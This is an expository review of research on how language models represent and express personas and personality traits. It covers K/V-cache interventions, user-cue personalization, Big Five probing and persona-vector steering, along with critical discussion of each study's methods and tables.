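A persona has to influence every word of a reply, not just one answer letter, and much of this influence passes through the key/value cache. For each token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced these stored keys and values in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers.

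They turned to the cache after steering a single late layer at each step. In most of these runs, the activation at the next token had moved back by almost exactly the amount they had added, which they describe as a restoring force. The architecture is enough to explain this, because a vector added at the output of layer 28 reaches only the layers above it and can affect layer 28 at the next token only through the choice of word.

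The cache experiment used the personas of Nurse Reyes, a terse, deadpan emergency nurse, and Priya, an anxious, apologetic graduate of a coding bootcamp. The researchers had the model answer as Priya and saved its keys and values at each step. They then had it answer as the nurse while they overwrote the cache in selected layers with Priya's. All 13 versions of the intervention used the same question, about a dead sourdough starter, with ten replies of up to 50 tokens each.

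To measure expression, they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". They also divided the number of different words by the total number of words, which gives a low figure for repetitive text. Finally, they scored whether the activation at layer 28 was closer to the nurse's average (a negative score) or Priya's (a positive score).

| Layers replaced | Priya phrases per 100 words | Different words / all words | Position at layer 28 |
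|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 |

Sun and colleagues stress that the values in the replaced layers closely matched Priya's in every case, but only replacing layers 9–20 produced varied text with many Priya phrases. The match results from the copying, so it isn't evidence that the model represented Priya. Layer 28 is more informative. After early replacement, both its values and the text stayed closer to the nurse than to Priya. After middle, late and full replacement, its values moved about equally far towards Priya's, but the replies ranged from fairly varied to highly repetitive. These results distinguish representing a persona from writing fluently more clearly than they distinguish it from expressing the persona.

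Some kinds of broken text also raise the phrase count. "Three months" counts as a Priya phrase, so the count rose when full replacement produced "three months, three months, three months". Over the first 40 words, the model used 24.8 Priya phrases per 100 words under full replacement, compared with 17.5 when the researchers simply prompted it to be Priya. They acknowledge that hesitant phrases cannot distinguish an anxious character from damaged text, and they do not claim to have controlled the persona's behaviour.

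Priya's saved cache also contained information about the words already used in Priya's reply. To test whether this explained the shift, the researchers ran the nurse and Priya prompts on an identical sequence of reply tokens and copied the keys and values across at each step. Replacing the middle layers still moved layer 28 to +3.60, so information about earlier words cannot account for most of that shift. This control also gives a clearer example of representation without expression. Full replacement moved layer 28 further towards Priya than late replacement did (+2.83 against +2.42), but produced only 3.3 Priya phrases per 100 words, compared with 9.2 for late replacement. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the test used one pair of personas, one question and ten replies per condition.

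Within the middle range, replacing layers 13–16 or 17–20 produced about six Priya phrases per 100 words, compared with 0.5 for layers 9–12. Because the cache acts only through attention, this broadly agrees with Poonia and Jain, who identified middle attention layers in a smaller model. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a study of role-play, describes a compatible sequence in which the model gathers clues about a character, combines them, and then puts the result into words.

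### Cues about the user

A chat model can also change its answers based on who the user seems to be, while remaining the Assistant. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied this in five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write matched conversations in which the user either gave hints associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, or made neutral remarks. The user never stated an identity, and every conversation ended with a request for five films.

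Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints associated with White users had no significant effect in any. These changes do not show that a model inferred the user's identity. A model that recommends films about Black culture after a mention of Kwanzaa may just be continuing the topic, and Yan and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish this from inferring identity.

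To locate the effect, they copied the activation of the last prompt token from the hinted conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time. They scored each layer by

1 − D(patched, hinted) / D(neutral, hinted),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. (They add a small constant to the denominator and limit the score to between 0 and 1.) If the patch reduces the divergence from 0.20 to 0.05, the score is about 0.75. At the last layer the score has to be 1, because the copied activation alone determines the next token. High scores in late layers may therefore show only that the information has arrived there, not that those layers worked out anything about the user.

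Yan and colleagues averaged the size of the activation difference over the ten highest-scoring layers and compared it with the change in recommendations. Across the 50 conversations in a condition, the correlation reached 0.87. Part of this correlation is expected because they chose the layers by their effect on the output in the same conversations.

Removing a direction gives the stronger causal evidence. The researchers averaged the activation differences for race, gender or age to get a direction for each. In conversations with hints about two of these attributes, they took one attribute's direction, made it orthogonal to the other's, and subtracted α times each activation's component along it. Setting α = 1 removes that component entirely. For Qwen3-8B, in conversations with hints about race and age, the share of films associated with a race fell by 0.059, or about 0.3 of a film per list.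 Disturbing the activations equally along a random direction did not reduce this share.

The main comparisons with prompting use α = 5, which reverses the part of the activation along the direction and makes it four times as large. At that strength, the intervention moved Qwen3-8B's recommendations away from the hinted ones by up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did, measured by similarity of plot summaries. The advantage is much less clear when the intervention only removes that part of the activation, or when the measure is the share of films associated with an identity. In the same race-and-age conversations, the instruction lowered that share by 0.049, almost as much as removal did. With hints about race and gender, the instruction lowered it by 0.044 and removal by 0.019. In Llama 3 8B, the instruction lowered the share of gender- and age-associated films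 by 0.054–0.076, while the intervention slightly raised it even at the strength that worked best.

Removing one attribute sometimes had little effect on another. In Mistral 7B, the gender intervention at α = 5 lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and barely changed the share of race-associated films (+0.004). In Qwen3-8B, however, removing race at α = 4 lowered the share of age-associated films almost as much as the share of race-associated films (0.104 against 0.130). All of these directions came from hints about the user, not from a persona assigned to the model. Their effect on a model told to answer as an Asian student is untested.

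## Reading Big Five scores from 406 fictional characters

A direction for extraversion should place a moderately sociable character between a recluse and a show-off. Patching a single word doesn't test this, because it compares two fixed conditions, such as a good student and a bad one. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used 406 characters from television, film and books to look for such graded directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions separated new personality words well but gave only limited control over what the model wrote.

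### Scores and descriptions from one model

Frising and Balcells asked the model to answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each character. The model rated ten statements per trait on a five-point scale and briefly explained each answer. As the media tycoon Logan Roy, it strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others" because he puts his own goals first. As the gangster Tony Soprano, it disagreed, citing his loyalty to family and friends. The answers gave each character a score for each trait, and the explanations served as the character's description.

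The researchers then put the descriptions into new prompts, told the model to respond consistently with them, and asked ten questions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Some questions, such as one about a difficult decision, leave room for personality, while others, such as one about the primary colours, leave almost none. At every layer, they saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average over all prompt tokens, and the average over the tokens of the reply.

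The same model therefore supplied the scores, the descriptions and the activations. This doesn't invalidate the method, because a score only has to match the description, even if it is wrong about the character. But a mistaken idea of what agreeableness means would affect all three. Frising and Balcells checked that the scores fell within the range of 300,000 human respondents, but this is weak evidence that any one character's score is right. A more independent check was available, because they took their characters from a website where volunteers rate them on hundreds of traits.

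The descriptions also put the trait into words, so a direction built from prompt tokens may partly reflect that wording. They can also reveal who the character is. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-5 the descriptions of Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley of *Downton Abbey*, its first guess was right both times, with a stated confidence of 95%. The activations may reflect what the model knows about a character as well as the trait. Averaging over many characters should reduce this effect.

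### Fitting a direction to the scores

For each trait and layer, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, then fitted

s = w · a + b + ε,

where s is the score, a the average activation for that score, and ε the error. The weights w are the trait direction. They found that averaging stabilised the regression and gave the same directions across different prompts.

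The toy model with two-number activations shows how regression relates to the difference of means. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for characters who score 40 and (1, 2) for those who score 20. The smallest weights that fit both are w = (8, −4), with b = 20, and these weights are a multiple of the difference (2, −1). A new activation of (2, 2) gets a predicted score of 28. Regression extends the difference of means to many levels of a trait.

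The regression can also fit meaningless scores. With two weights and a constant, it can exactly fit any scores assigned to three averages, unless the averages lie on one line. Ten five-point statements give totals from 10 to 50, so averaging the activations of characters with the same score gives at most 41 averages per trait, while each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers. Even if each of the ten questions contributed its own averages, there would be only 410. The regression could fit randomly assigned scores just as well, so a close fit is not evidence of a trait direction. Frising and Balcells do not report how well the directions predict the scores of characters left out of the fitting. Averaging also hides how much characters with the same score differ, which determines how accurately a direction can predict an individual character's score.

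### New adjectives and new dialogue

The evidence therefore has to come from material outside the regression. Frising and Balcells prompted the model to answer in keeping with an adjective that psychologists associate with the high or low end of a trait, then projected the last prompt token's activation onto that trait's direction. The projections for high and low adjectives separated cleanly for all five traits, most clearly in the middle to late layers, which would not happen if the directions were fitted only to noise.

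The directions may still be picking up something broader than the trait, such as the difference between praise and criticism. High-end adjectives for agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability are mostly compliments, and low-end ones are often criticisms, so a direction that separated praise from criticism would do well on all four. One could test this by checking whether the agreeableness direction also separates "organised" from "careless", which are conscientiousness adjectives. The published test applies each direction only to its own trait's adjectives.

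*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* includes a harder test. The researchers built directions in Qwen 2.5 7B for 385 pairs of opposites, such as warm and cold, then ran the model on quoted lines from 256 characters not used to build the directions. For each character, they correlated the projections on all 385 directions with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and 95% of characters had a positive correlation. The median rose to 0.40 on the 195 pairs where the model's arrangement of traits agreed best with the human one.

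These correlations are modest, and some of the agreement could come from traits that most of the characters share. If most fictional heroes are brave and clever, a method that gave every character the same heroic profile would also correlate with many of the ratings. The researchers' comparison with shuffled traits does not rule this out. The errors also suggest that the directions capture how a character speaks, which can differ from what the character is like. For example, Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, whereas people rated him as spontaneous.

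### How separate the five directions are

At layer 18, Frising and Balcells found little overlap between the regression directions for different traits. Directions for the same trait lined up reasonably well across the three token positions. They conclude that the model has several trait axes nearly at right angles to each other.

The agreement across token positions supports this conclusion better than the lack of overlap does. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.01 (a cosine of 1 would mean the same direction). Regressions that fitted mostly noise could therefore also produce five directions with little overlap, but they would be less likely to find similar directions at different positions.

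The researchers also computed, for each trait, the direction along which the activations vary most, ignoring the scores. At the last token, these directions were nearly orthogonal to the regression directions, so the largest differences between characters did not correspond to the Big Five. The directions for different traits tended to align with each other, which Frising and Balcells see as a possible sign that personality has a shared, lower-dimensional structure. But the same characters supplied the activations for every trait, so the directions would be similar even without such a structure.

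Other methods find more overlap. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, two axes, one related to intellectual competence and the other to warmth, accounted for 59% of the variance among the 385 directions. The arrangement of the traits also correlated at 0.77 with that in human ratings. People tend to see some traits as going together, so a model that has learned their impressions should have overlapping directions. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found slight coupling between the Big Five directions they used for steering. Forcing the directions to be orthogonal did not stop one trait's vector from affecting other traits in the output, and could weaken the steering. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), training five probes in sequence, while accounting for the shifts caused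 by earlier ones, produced less overlap than training them separately. The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on how researchers build the directions, and low overlap does not guarantee independent control.

### Steering the choice of statements

Frising and Balcells steered by adding α times the trait direction to the activation of the last prompt token in every layer. They found that replies stayed coherent up to |α| = 0.4 and turned to gibberish beyond it. The limit doesn't seem to be sharp, because the sample replies they print at ±0.5 are fluent. It also can't be compared with strengths in other papers, because the size of the shift also depends on the length of the vector.

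Their main test gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that best fitted its persona. The results depended on where the direction came from:

| Source of the direction | Effect on the choices |
|---|---|
| Regression on the prompt average | Moved steadily from one extreme to the other |
| Regression on the reply average | Moved more gradually but less reliably |
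| Regression on the last prompt token | Levelled off at about 60% of one kind and 40% of the other |
| Greatest variation, ignoring scores | No consistent effect |

The first result is a clear causal effect, but the test is close to the training material. Frising and Balcells say that five of the ten statements come from the original questionnaire, but six appear in their own list of its items, including "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot". The prompt average comes from text where a character explains answers to such statements, which may be why it worked best here. The test also covers only extraversion, and choosing a statement is a form of self-description.

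Frising and Balcells saw little effect of steering in open-ended replies, which they read but did not score. They print one reply at each of five steering strengths, and each reply describes a different difficult decision, ranging from a quarrel with a friend to giving up a music career. Random sampling alone would also produce different stories, so one reply per strength can't show whether steering had an effect.

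The choice of vector may have weakened the steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that probe weights that predict truthfulness well can steer it poorly. *The Steerable Self* reports that, in small Llama models, difference-of-means vectors moved Big Five traits in both directions and raised an LLM judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer, but steering with probe weights did not reliably change behaviour.

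### When the prompt describes a character

The steering effect disappeared when the system prompt described an extraverted character. The model kept choosing statements that fitted the description, whatever the value of α. Frising and Balcells suggest that natural-language instructions take precedence over changes to activations.

Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The description was of an extravert, so steering towards extraversion had little left to change, and only steering towards introversion tested the override. The description also had more opportunity to influence the reply, because it occupied many tokens that the model could attend to at each step, while the steering changed only one token. Later tokens could pick up the effect of steering through attention, but the steering didn't directly change their activations. This may also help explain the weak results in open-ended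 replies, where one altered token has to influence a long text.

Which tokens are steered can matter. Using a different model and agent traits, Yap compared steering all tokens, only prompt tokens, and only generated tokens. Steering all tokens worked best for autonomy and tool use, while steering only prompt tokens worked best for deference. Even the prompt-only condition changed every prompt token, a broader intervention than Frising and Balcells used. Ju and colleagues' token-by-token edits often overrode explicit personality instructions, but those instructions named a single trait, and a full character description may be harder to override.

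### Larger changes along single-trait directions

Frising and Balcells contrast their five axes with a "single global personality direction" that they attribute to *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024). That description is inaccurate, because Allbert and colleagues computed a separate difference of means for each of 179 traits in Llama 3 8B, comparing a prompt for the trait with a neutral one. They chose layer 18, where they saw the greatest effect.

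Their formula sets the amount of the trait directly:

h′ = h − (h · r)r + αmr,

where r is the trait direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average projection of the trait-prompted activations. The first subtraction removes whatever amount of the trait was present, and the last term puts in α times the average amount. In the toy model, m is 2.24, so with α = 1.3 every activation ends up with a projection of 2.91. The activation (2, 2) becomes (3.8, 1.1). Ordinary steering would leave the differences between activations intact.

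The changes were easy to see. Asked how a company should enter a new market, the "shy" model stammered and worried about failure, while the "narcissistic" one called itself a benevolent genius. However, the only evidence for control is examples like these, without scores or a comparison with random vectors. The model hardly changed below about α = 1.3 and its text became garbled above 1.4, so the useful range was narrow. The prompts used to derive the directions prescribed a way of speaking as well as a trait. The "introverted" prompt, for example, included instructions to be reserved and to mention enjoying quiet. Such directions may produce a more obvious performance than a direction fitted to the average of many extraverted characters.

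Allbert and colleagues also sorted the 179 directions into 20 groups. Many groups make sense, such as the one with "altruistic", "compassionate", "empathetic" and "sympathetic", but another puts "home-body" with "extroverted" and "outgoing". Subtracting a neutral run may contribute to such errors, because every direction then includes whatever the model does when it adopts any strong personality. Subtracting one end of a trait from the other cancels much of what they share.

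### Measuring a trait without questionnaire answers

If researchers can use a direction to read a trait more reliably than to control it, the direction may be more useful for measurement. Questionnaire scores often change when researchers reword the statements. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) instead proposes Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), which estimates a model's default level of a trait from its activations.

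The model first answers the same questions under three prompts: one that encourages the trait, one that discourages it, and a neutral one. An LLM judge scores the encouraged and discouraged replies from 0 to 100. The researchers then average the activations over the replies to each prompt and calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line between the other two:

c = [(μ_neutral − μ_low) · (μ_high − μ_low)] / ‖μ_high − μ_low‖².

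They limit c to between 0 and 1, and calculate the trait score as

score = s_low + c(s_high − s_low),

where s_low and s_high are the judge's average scores. In the toy model, if the high average is (3, 1), the low one (1, 2) and the neutral one (2, 2), then c = 0.4. With judge scores of 95 and 15, the model's trait score is 15 + 0.4 × 80 = 47.

This calculation requires the trait to change evenly along the line and the neutral prompt to fall close to it. Ma and colleagues present a supporting theory, but it assumes that trait scores are locally linear, with an error that may grow with the square of the shift. The two extremes may well be too far apart for that approximation. The theory also predicts that traits with orthogonal directions can be combined, while those with opposed directions force a trade-off. The experiments measure how stable the scores are but do not test the linearity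 assumption.

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with open-ended elicitation, in which a judge scores free-form answers. They tested each method with ten sets of prompts that differed in their questions or wording. The table gives the average extraversion score and its standard deviation across those sets.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
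| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 75.0 ± 11.2 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 70.8 ± 14.9 |
| Open-ended elicitation | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 37.0 ± 24.9 |
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait and model, both here and when the researchers varied the role-play instructions. Sometimes the advantage was tiny, as with agreeableness in Qwen (0.68 against 0.69 for open-ended elicitation). The variations also differed by method, since the questionnaire tests reworded the same statements while the other two methods used different questions.

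A useful measure must distinguish between models as well as give stable scores, since a method that always returned 50 would be perfectly stable. On extraversion, PVNI distinguishes between models better than open-ended elicitation, because its scores vary much less between prompts while the three models remain 17 points apart. On neuroticism, PVNI's average standard deviation is 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 for open-ended elicitation, but its scores for the three models span 4.4 points, compared with 16.7. PVNI is therefore no more precise on neuroticism relative to the differences between models.

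The methods also rank the models differently on extraversion. PVNI puts Mistral first and Qwen last, while open-ended elicitation gives the reverse order. Stable scores don't show which ranking is right, and PVNI still depends on a judge and on prompts chosen to represent the two extremes. Accuracy could be tested by changing a model's extraversion by a known amount, for example through further training, and checking whether the PVNI score follows its behaviour.

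## Building trait vectors from contrasting prompts

Frising and Balcells needed questionnaire scores for 406 characters to fit their directions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a simpler method that automatically builds a vector from a short written description of a trait. Other researchers have since used it to map dozens of traits and to combine several of them in one reply. The method gives strong control over many single traits but much weaker control over combinations. The angle between two vectors does not reliably predict whether they will interfere with each other.

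### From a description to a vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the method to build vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. One of their ten traits is "consistent", the low end of openness, which they describe as a preference for routine and proven methods. The pipeline has six steps:

1. A strong language model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) reads the description and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. One prompt for "consistent" tells the model to favour established methods, and its partner tells it to favour novel ones. The questions, such as how a teacher should design a curriculum, allow either kind of answer.
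2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are for testing.
3. An LLM judge scores the replies for the trait from 0 to 100. The scores serve as a filter, so that one group contains only replies that show the trait and the other only replies that don't.
4. At each layer, the researchers average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each reply, and then over the replies in each group.
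5. They subtract one average from the other, and this difference of means is the trait vector.
6. They steer with the vector at several layers and keep the layer where it works best.

The choice of model to write the prompts has only a moderate effect. When a Qwen model with about one billion parameters replaced Claude, the vectors' average score on a personality benchmark fell from 9.60 to 8.93 out of 10.

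The activations are averaged over only the reply, but attention can carry information from the system prompt into them, so the vector may partly represent having been told to favour tradition. Filtering the replies with the judge can't remove this effect, because the two groups still have different kinds of system prompt. One could check for it by rerunning the same replies through the model without the system prompts and seeing whether the difference between the groups remains.

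A vector can work well at one layer and poorly at another. At α = 1, the vector for carelessness produced a trait score of 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25, compared with 2.8 without steering. Across all ten vectors, layer 20 averaged 71.4 and the other four tested layers averaged between 50.5 and 56.9, but carelessness alone accounts for nearly half of layer 20's lead over layer 15. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that the lengths of trait vectors also vary considerably between layers, so the same α changes the activations by different amounts, and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth.

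### An audit of 53 traits

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the pipeline on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits describe a clinician talking to a patient, 19 are general (including the Big Five), eight describe a primary-school teacher, and nine describe an AI agent at work. For each trait, they steered at several layers with strengths up to α = 2.5 and used gpt-oss-20b to score the replies.

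They sorted the traits by B, the average trait score without steering, and Δ, the rise in the score at α = 2.5, averaged over the tested layers.

- A *natural* trait is one the model already shows (B of at least 70, Δ of at most 10).
- A *steerable* trait is one that steering brings out (B below 70, Δ of at least 10).
- An *intractable* trait has a low baseline and barely rises, or the model doesn't produce usable examples of it.

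| Group | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean Δ | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

In total, Qwen3-8B has 28 steerable traits, 24 natural traits and one intractable trait. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts are 18 steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, excluding one general trait, "evil", for which the pipeline produced no vector. Zeng and colleagues also found that a model may still have a behaviour even when the trait resists the standard pipeline.

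The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole rose by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness and hallucination each rose by about 40 points in Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training sets a model's defaults and steering mainly brings out departures from them.

Part of this pattern arises because a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only five points. The unsteered score alone reproduced 49 of 53 labels for Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss-20b, so the labels mostly describe how the models behave without steering. A fairer test of control over a natural trait would be to reduce it, which the audit did not do systematically. Feng and colleagues did, and at α = −1 dependability fell from 93.5 to 68.9 and calmness from 96.1 to 54.8, so default traits can be easy to steer downwards.

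Averaging over layers can also hide a vector that works well at only one layer. If a trait with a low baseline rose by 45 points at one of five layers and not at all at the others, Δ would be 9 and the trait would count as intractable. The labels also do not strictly follow the cut-offs. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b is labelled steerable although its baseline of 76.0 is above the limit of 70. Zeng and colleagues describe the labels as a coarse division, and moving the cut-off for Δ to 5 or 15 changes up to ten labels per model.

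A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Any large disturbance might make a model less accurate or less polite, so some of the rise in hallucination and impoliteness may not be specific to those vectors. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27 points, which could be a sign of such damage. The choice of judge also adds some uncertainty. When gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini both judged three traits in a third model, their scores followed much the same pattern, but gpt-oss-20b could still be biased when it scores its own replies.

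### Clinician traits and a psychologist's judgement

For the clinician traits, Zeng and colleagues compared the models' defaults with the judgments of a board-certified psychologist who did not know the steering results. The psychologist marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, all of them marked desirable: empathy, emotional containment, epistemic humility, trustworthiness, noticing strain in the relationship, and repairing it.

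The seventh was an exploratory stance, or asking open questions before drawing conclusions. The psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation, and neither model showed it strongly by default. The models' defaults therefore matched the psychologist's judgement on 16 of 17 traits. The paper's text describes all ten undesirable traits as steerable, but its table lists one clinician trait in each model as intractable. This discrepancy doesn't affect the count of 16, which depends only on which traits are natural.

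The match is unlikely to be due to chance, since six traits drawn at random from the 17 would all be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,770 draws. But the comparison is easy to pass because many of the trait names already imply a judgement, such as "premature reassurance", "excessive validation", "over-pathologizing" and "boundary-violating". The match therefore mainly shows that both models avoid recognised faults in single replies to a hypothetical patient. It doesn't show that they would make good clinicians over a long conversation, and it relies on one psychologist's opinion.

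### Scaling, adding and subtracting

Feng and colleagues built a separate vector for each end of each Big Five trait. The table shows the score GPT-4.1-mini gave for the target trait when they steered Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with that trait's vector.

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
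| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Most traits rise steadily with α. The exceptions are dependability and calmness, which start near the maximum, and self-interest, which hardly changes. Feng and colleagues attribute the small change in self-interest to safety training. This result may be specific to the model or measure, because their steered Llama 3 8B scored 4.75 out of 5 for the same end of agreeableness on a different benchmark.

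To test whether the effects of steering are proportional to α, Feng and colleagues adapted a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o turned each item into a situation, such as the evening before a job interview, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's reply from 1 to 5, so the test doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. For most traits, the correlation between α and the rating was above 0.9, which they take as strong evidence of linearity.

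Scores can change unevenly with α even when the correlation is that high. The nervousness scores in the table correlate with α at 0.95, but they change eight times as much between α = 1 and α = 2 as between −1 and 0. Almost all of the rise in carelessness comes between 0 and 1, so someone who wanted a slightly careless character would have to find the right α by trial and error.

Adding and subtracting trait vectors had the intended effects in the combinations tested on the questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than using the outgoing vector alone.

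### Adjusting the personality to the situation

A fixed vector gives a character the same mood in every situation. Feng and colleagues therefore had the model set the strength of each trait vector before each reply. It assigns each Big Five trait an adjustment between −2 and 2, based on the persona and the latest message. The system drops adjustments with an absolute value below 0.5, combines the remaining vectors and adds the sum at one layer while the model writes. This added 0.62 seconds to each reply, about 5.5%.

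In one example, a colleague invited a public defender with an urgent court deadline to a team lunch. The system raised dependability by 1 and lowered outgoingness by 1 and compassion by 0.5. The unsteered model thanked the colleague warmly and said it was swamped, while the steered model declined more firmly and mentioned the next day's hearings.

For a broader test, they wrote 800 such situations for 100 personas and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the steered and unsteered replies. It chose the steered reply in 73.2% of cases for Ministral 8B and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B, with four other models in between. Steered replies did much less well on depth and relevance, where they were chosen 48–61% of the time. The system worked best when it used only the current message. Including the whole conversation reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's overall win rate from 83.4% to 80.9%.

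These win rates are hard to trust. The judging prompt printed in the paper labels the first reply "Steered" and the second "Non-steered". If Feng and colleagues used it as printed, the labels showed which reply came from their method, and that reply always came first. The comparison also doesn't show that the vectors are necessary. Only the steered model had a separate step for working out what mood the situation called for, and writing the adjustments chosen in that step into the unsteered model's prompt might have worked as well.

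### Results against prompting and fine-tuning

PersonalityBench, a benchmark created by other researchers, gives a better comparison. It has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o rated Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies from 1 to 5 for each end of a trait, and the table shows the sum of the two ratings, so the maximum is 10.

| Method | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Average |
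|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait vectors | 9.69 | 9.26 | 9.45 | 9.79 | 9.81 | 9.60 |
| One-adjective prompt | 9.72 | 9.24 | 9.50 | 7.18 | 6.31 | 8.39 |
| Prompt with a fuller trait description | 9.68 | 9.24 | 9.46 | 9.54 | 9.21 | 9.43 |
| Changing selected neurons | 9.64 | 9.25 | 9.86 | 9.92 | 8.50 | 9.43 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.87 | 9.23 | 9.86 | 9.42 | 9.66 | 9.61 |

Trait vectors score almost as well as fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights for each trait. They score only slightly higher than the fuller prompt, and most of that difference comes from openness. Many of the scores are near the maximum, so the benchmark may not distinguish between the better methods.

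The large advantage over the one-adjective prompt is doubtful. In a second table, which lists the two ends of each trait separately, that prompt scores 4.77 for nervousness and 4.77 for calmness. These add up to 9.54, but in the main table 9.54 is the fuller prompt's neuroticism score and the one-adjective prompt scores 7.18. Either Feng and colleagues mislabelled a row in one of the tables, or they tested the one-adjective prompt in two different ways.

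### Orthogonal directions and independent behaviour

Several of the trait vectors in Feng and colleagues' paper overlap heavily. The cosine similarity between calm and dependable is 0.751, or 41 degrees apart, and between outgoing and careless it is 0.635. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, and treat this as a reason why vector arithmetic works.

Even perfect orthogonality would guarantee less than it seems to. If one adds αv₁ + βv₂ to an activation, its position along v₁ changes by

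α‖v₁‖ + β‖v₂‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the vectors. At a right angle the second term is zero, so v₂ doesn't affect the position along v₁ at that layer. The behaviour depends on what later layers do with the result. Suppose activations have two numbers, the vector for warmth is (1, 0) and the vector for humour is (0, 1). If later layers make the reply warmer in proportion to the sum of the two numbers, adding the humour vector raises warmth as much as adding the warmth vector does.

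To show that the traits are independent in practice, Feng and colleagues held the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, so extraversion was nearly independent of the compassionate vector. But agreeableness was not independent of the outgoing vector. Setting the compassionate vector to −1 lowered agreeableness by only about 6 points when the outgoing vector was applied, compared with about 19 points, to 71.8, when it was not.

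Overlapping vectors can also interfere less than their angle suggests. The nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601, but adding the nervous vector at α = 1 raised carelessness by only 7.7 points, compared with 81.0 for the careless vector. Side effects were also additive in this case, at a moderate strength. When Feng and colleagues added the nervous and inventive vectors together, carelessness reached 11.2, exactly the baseline plus the two separate effects.

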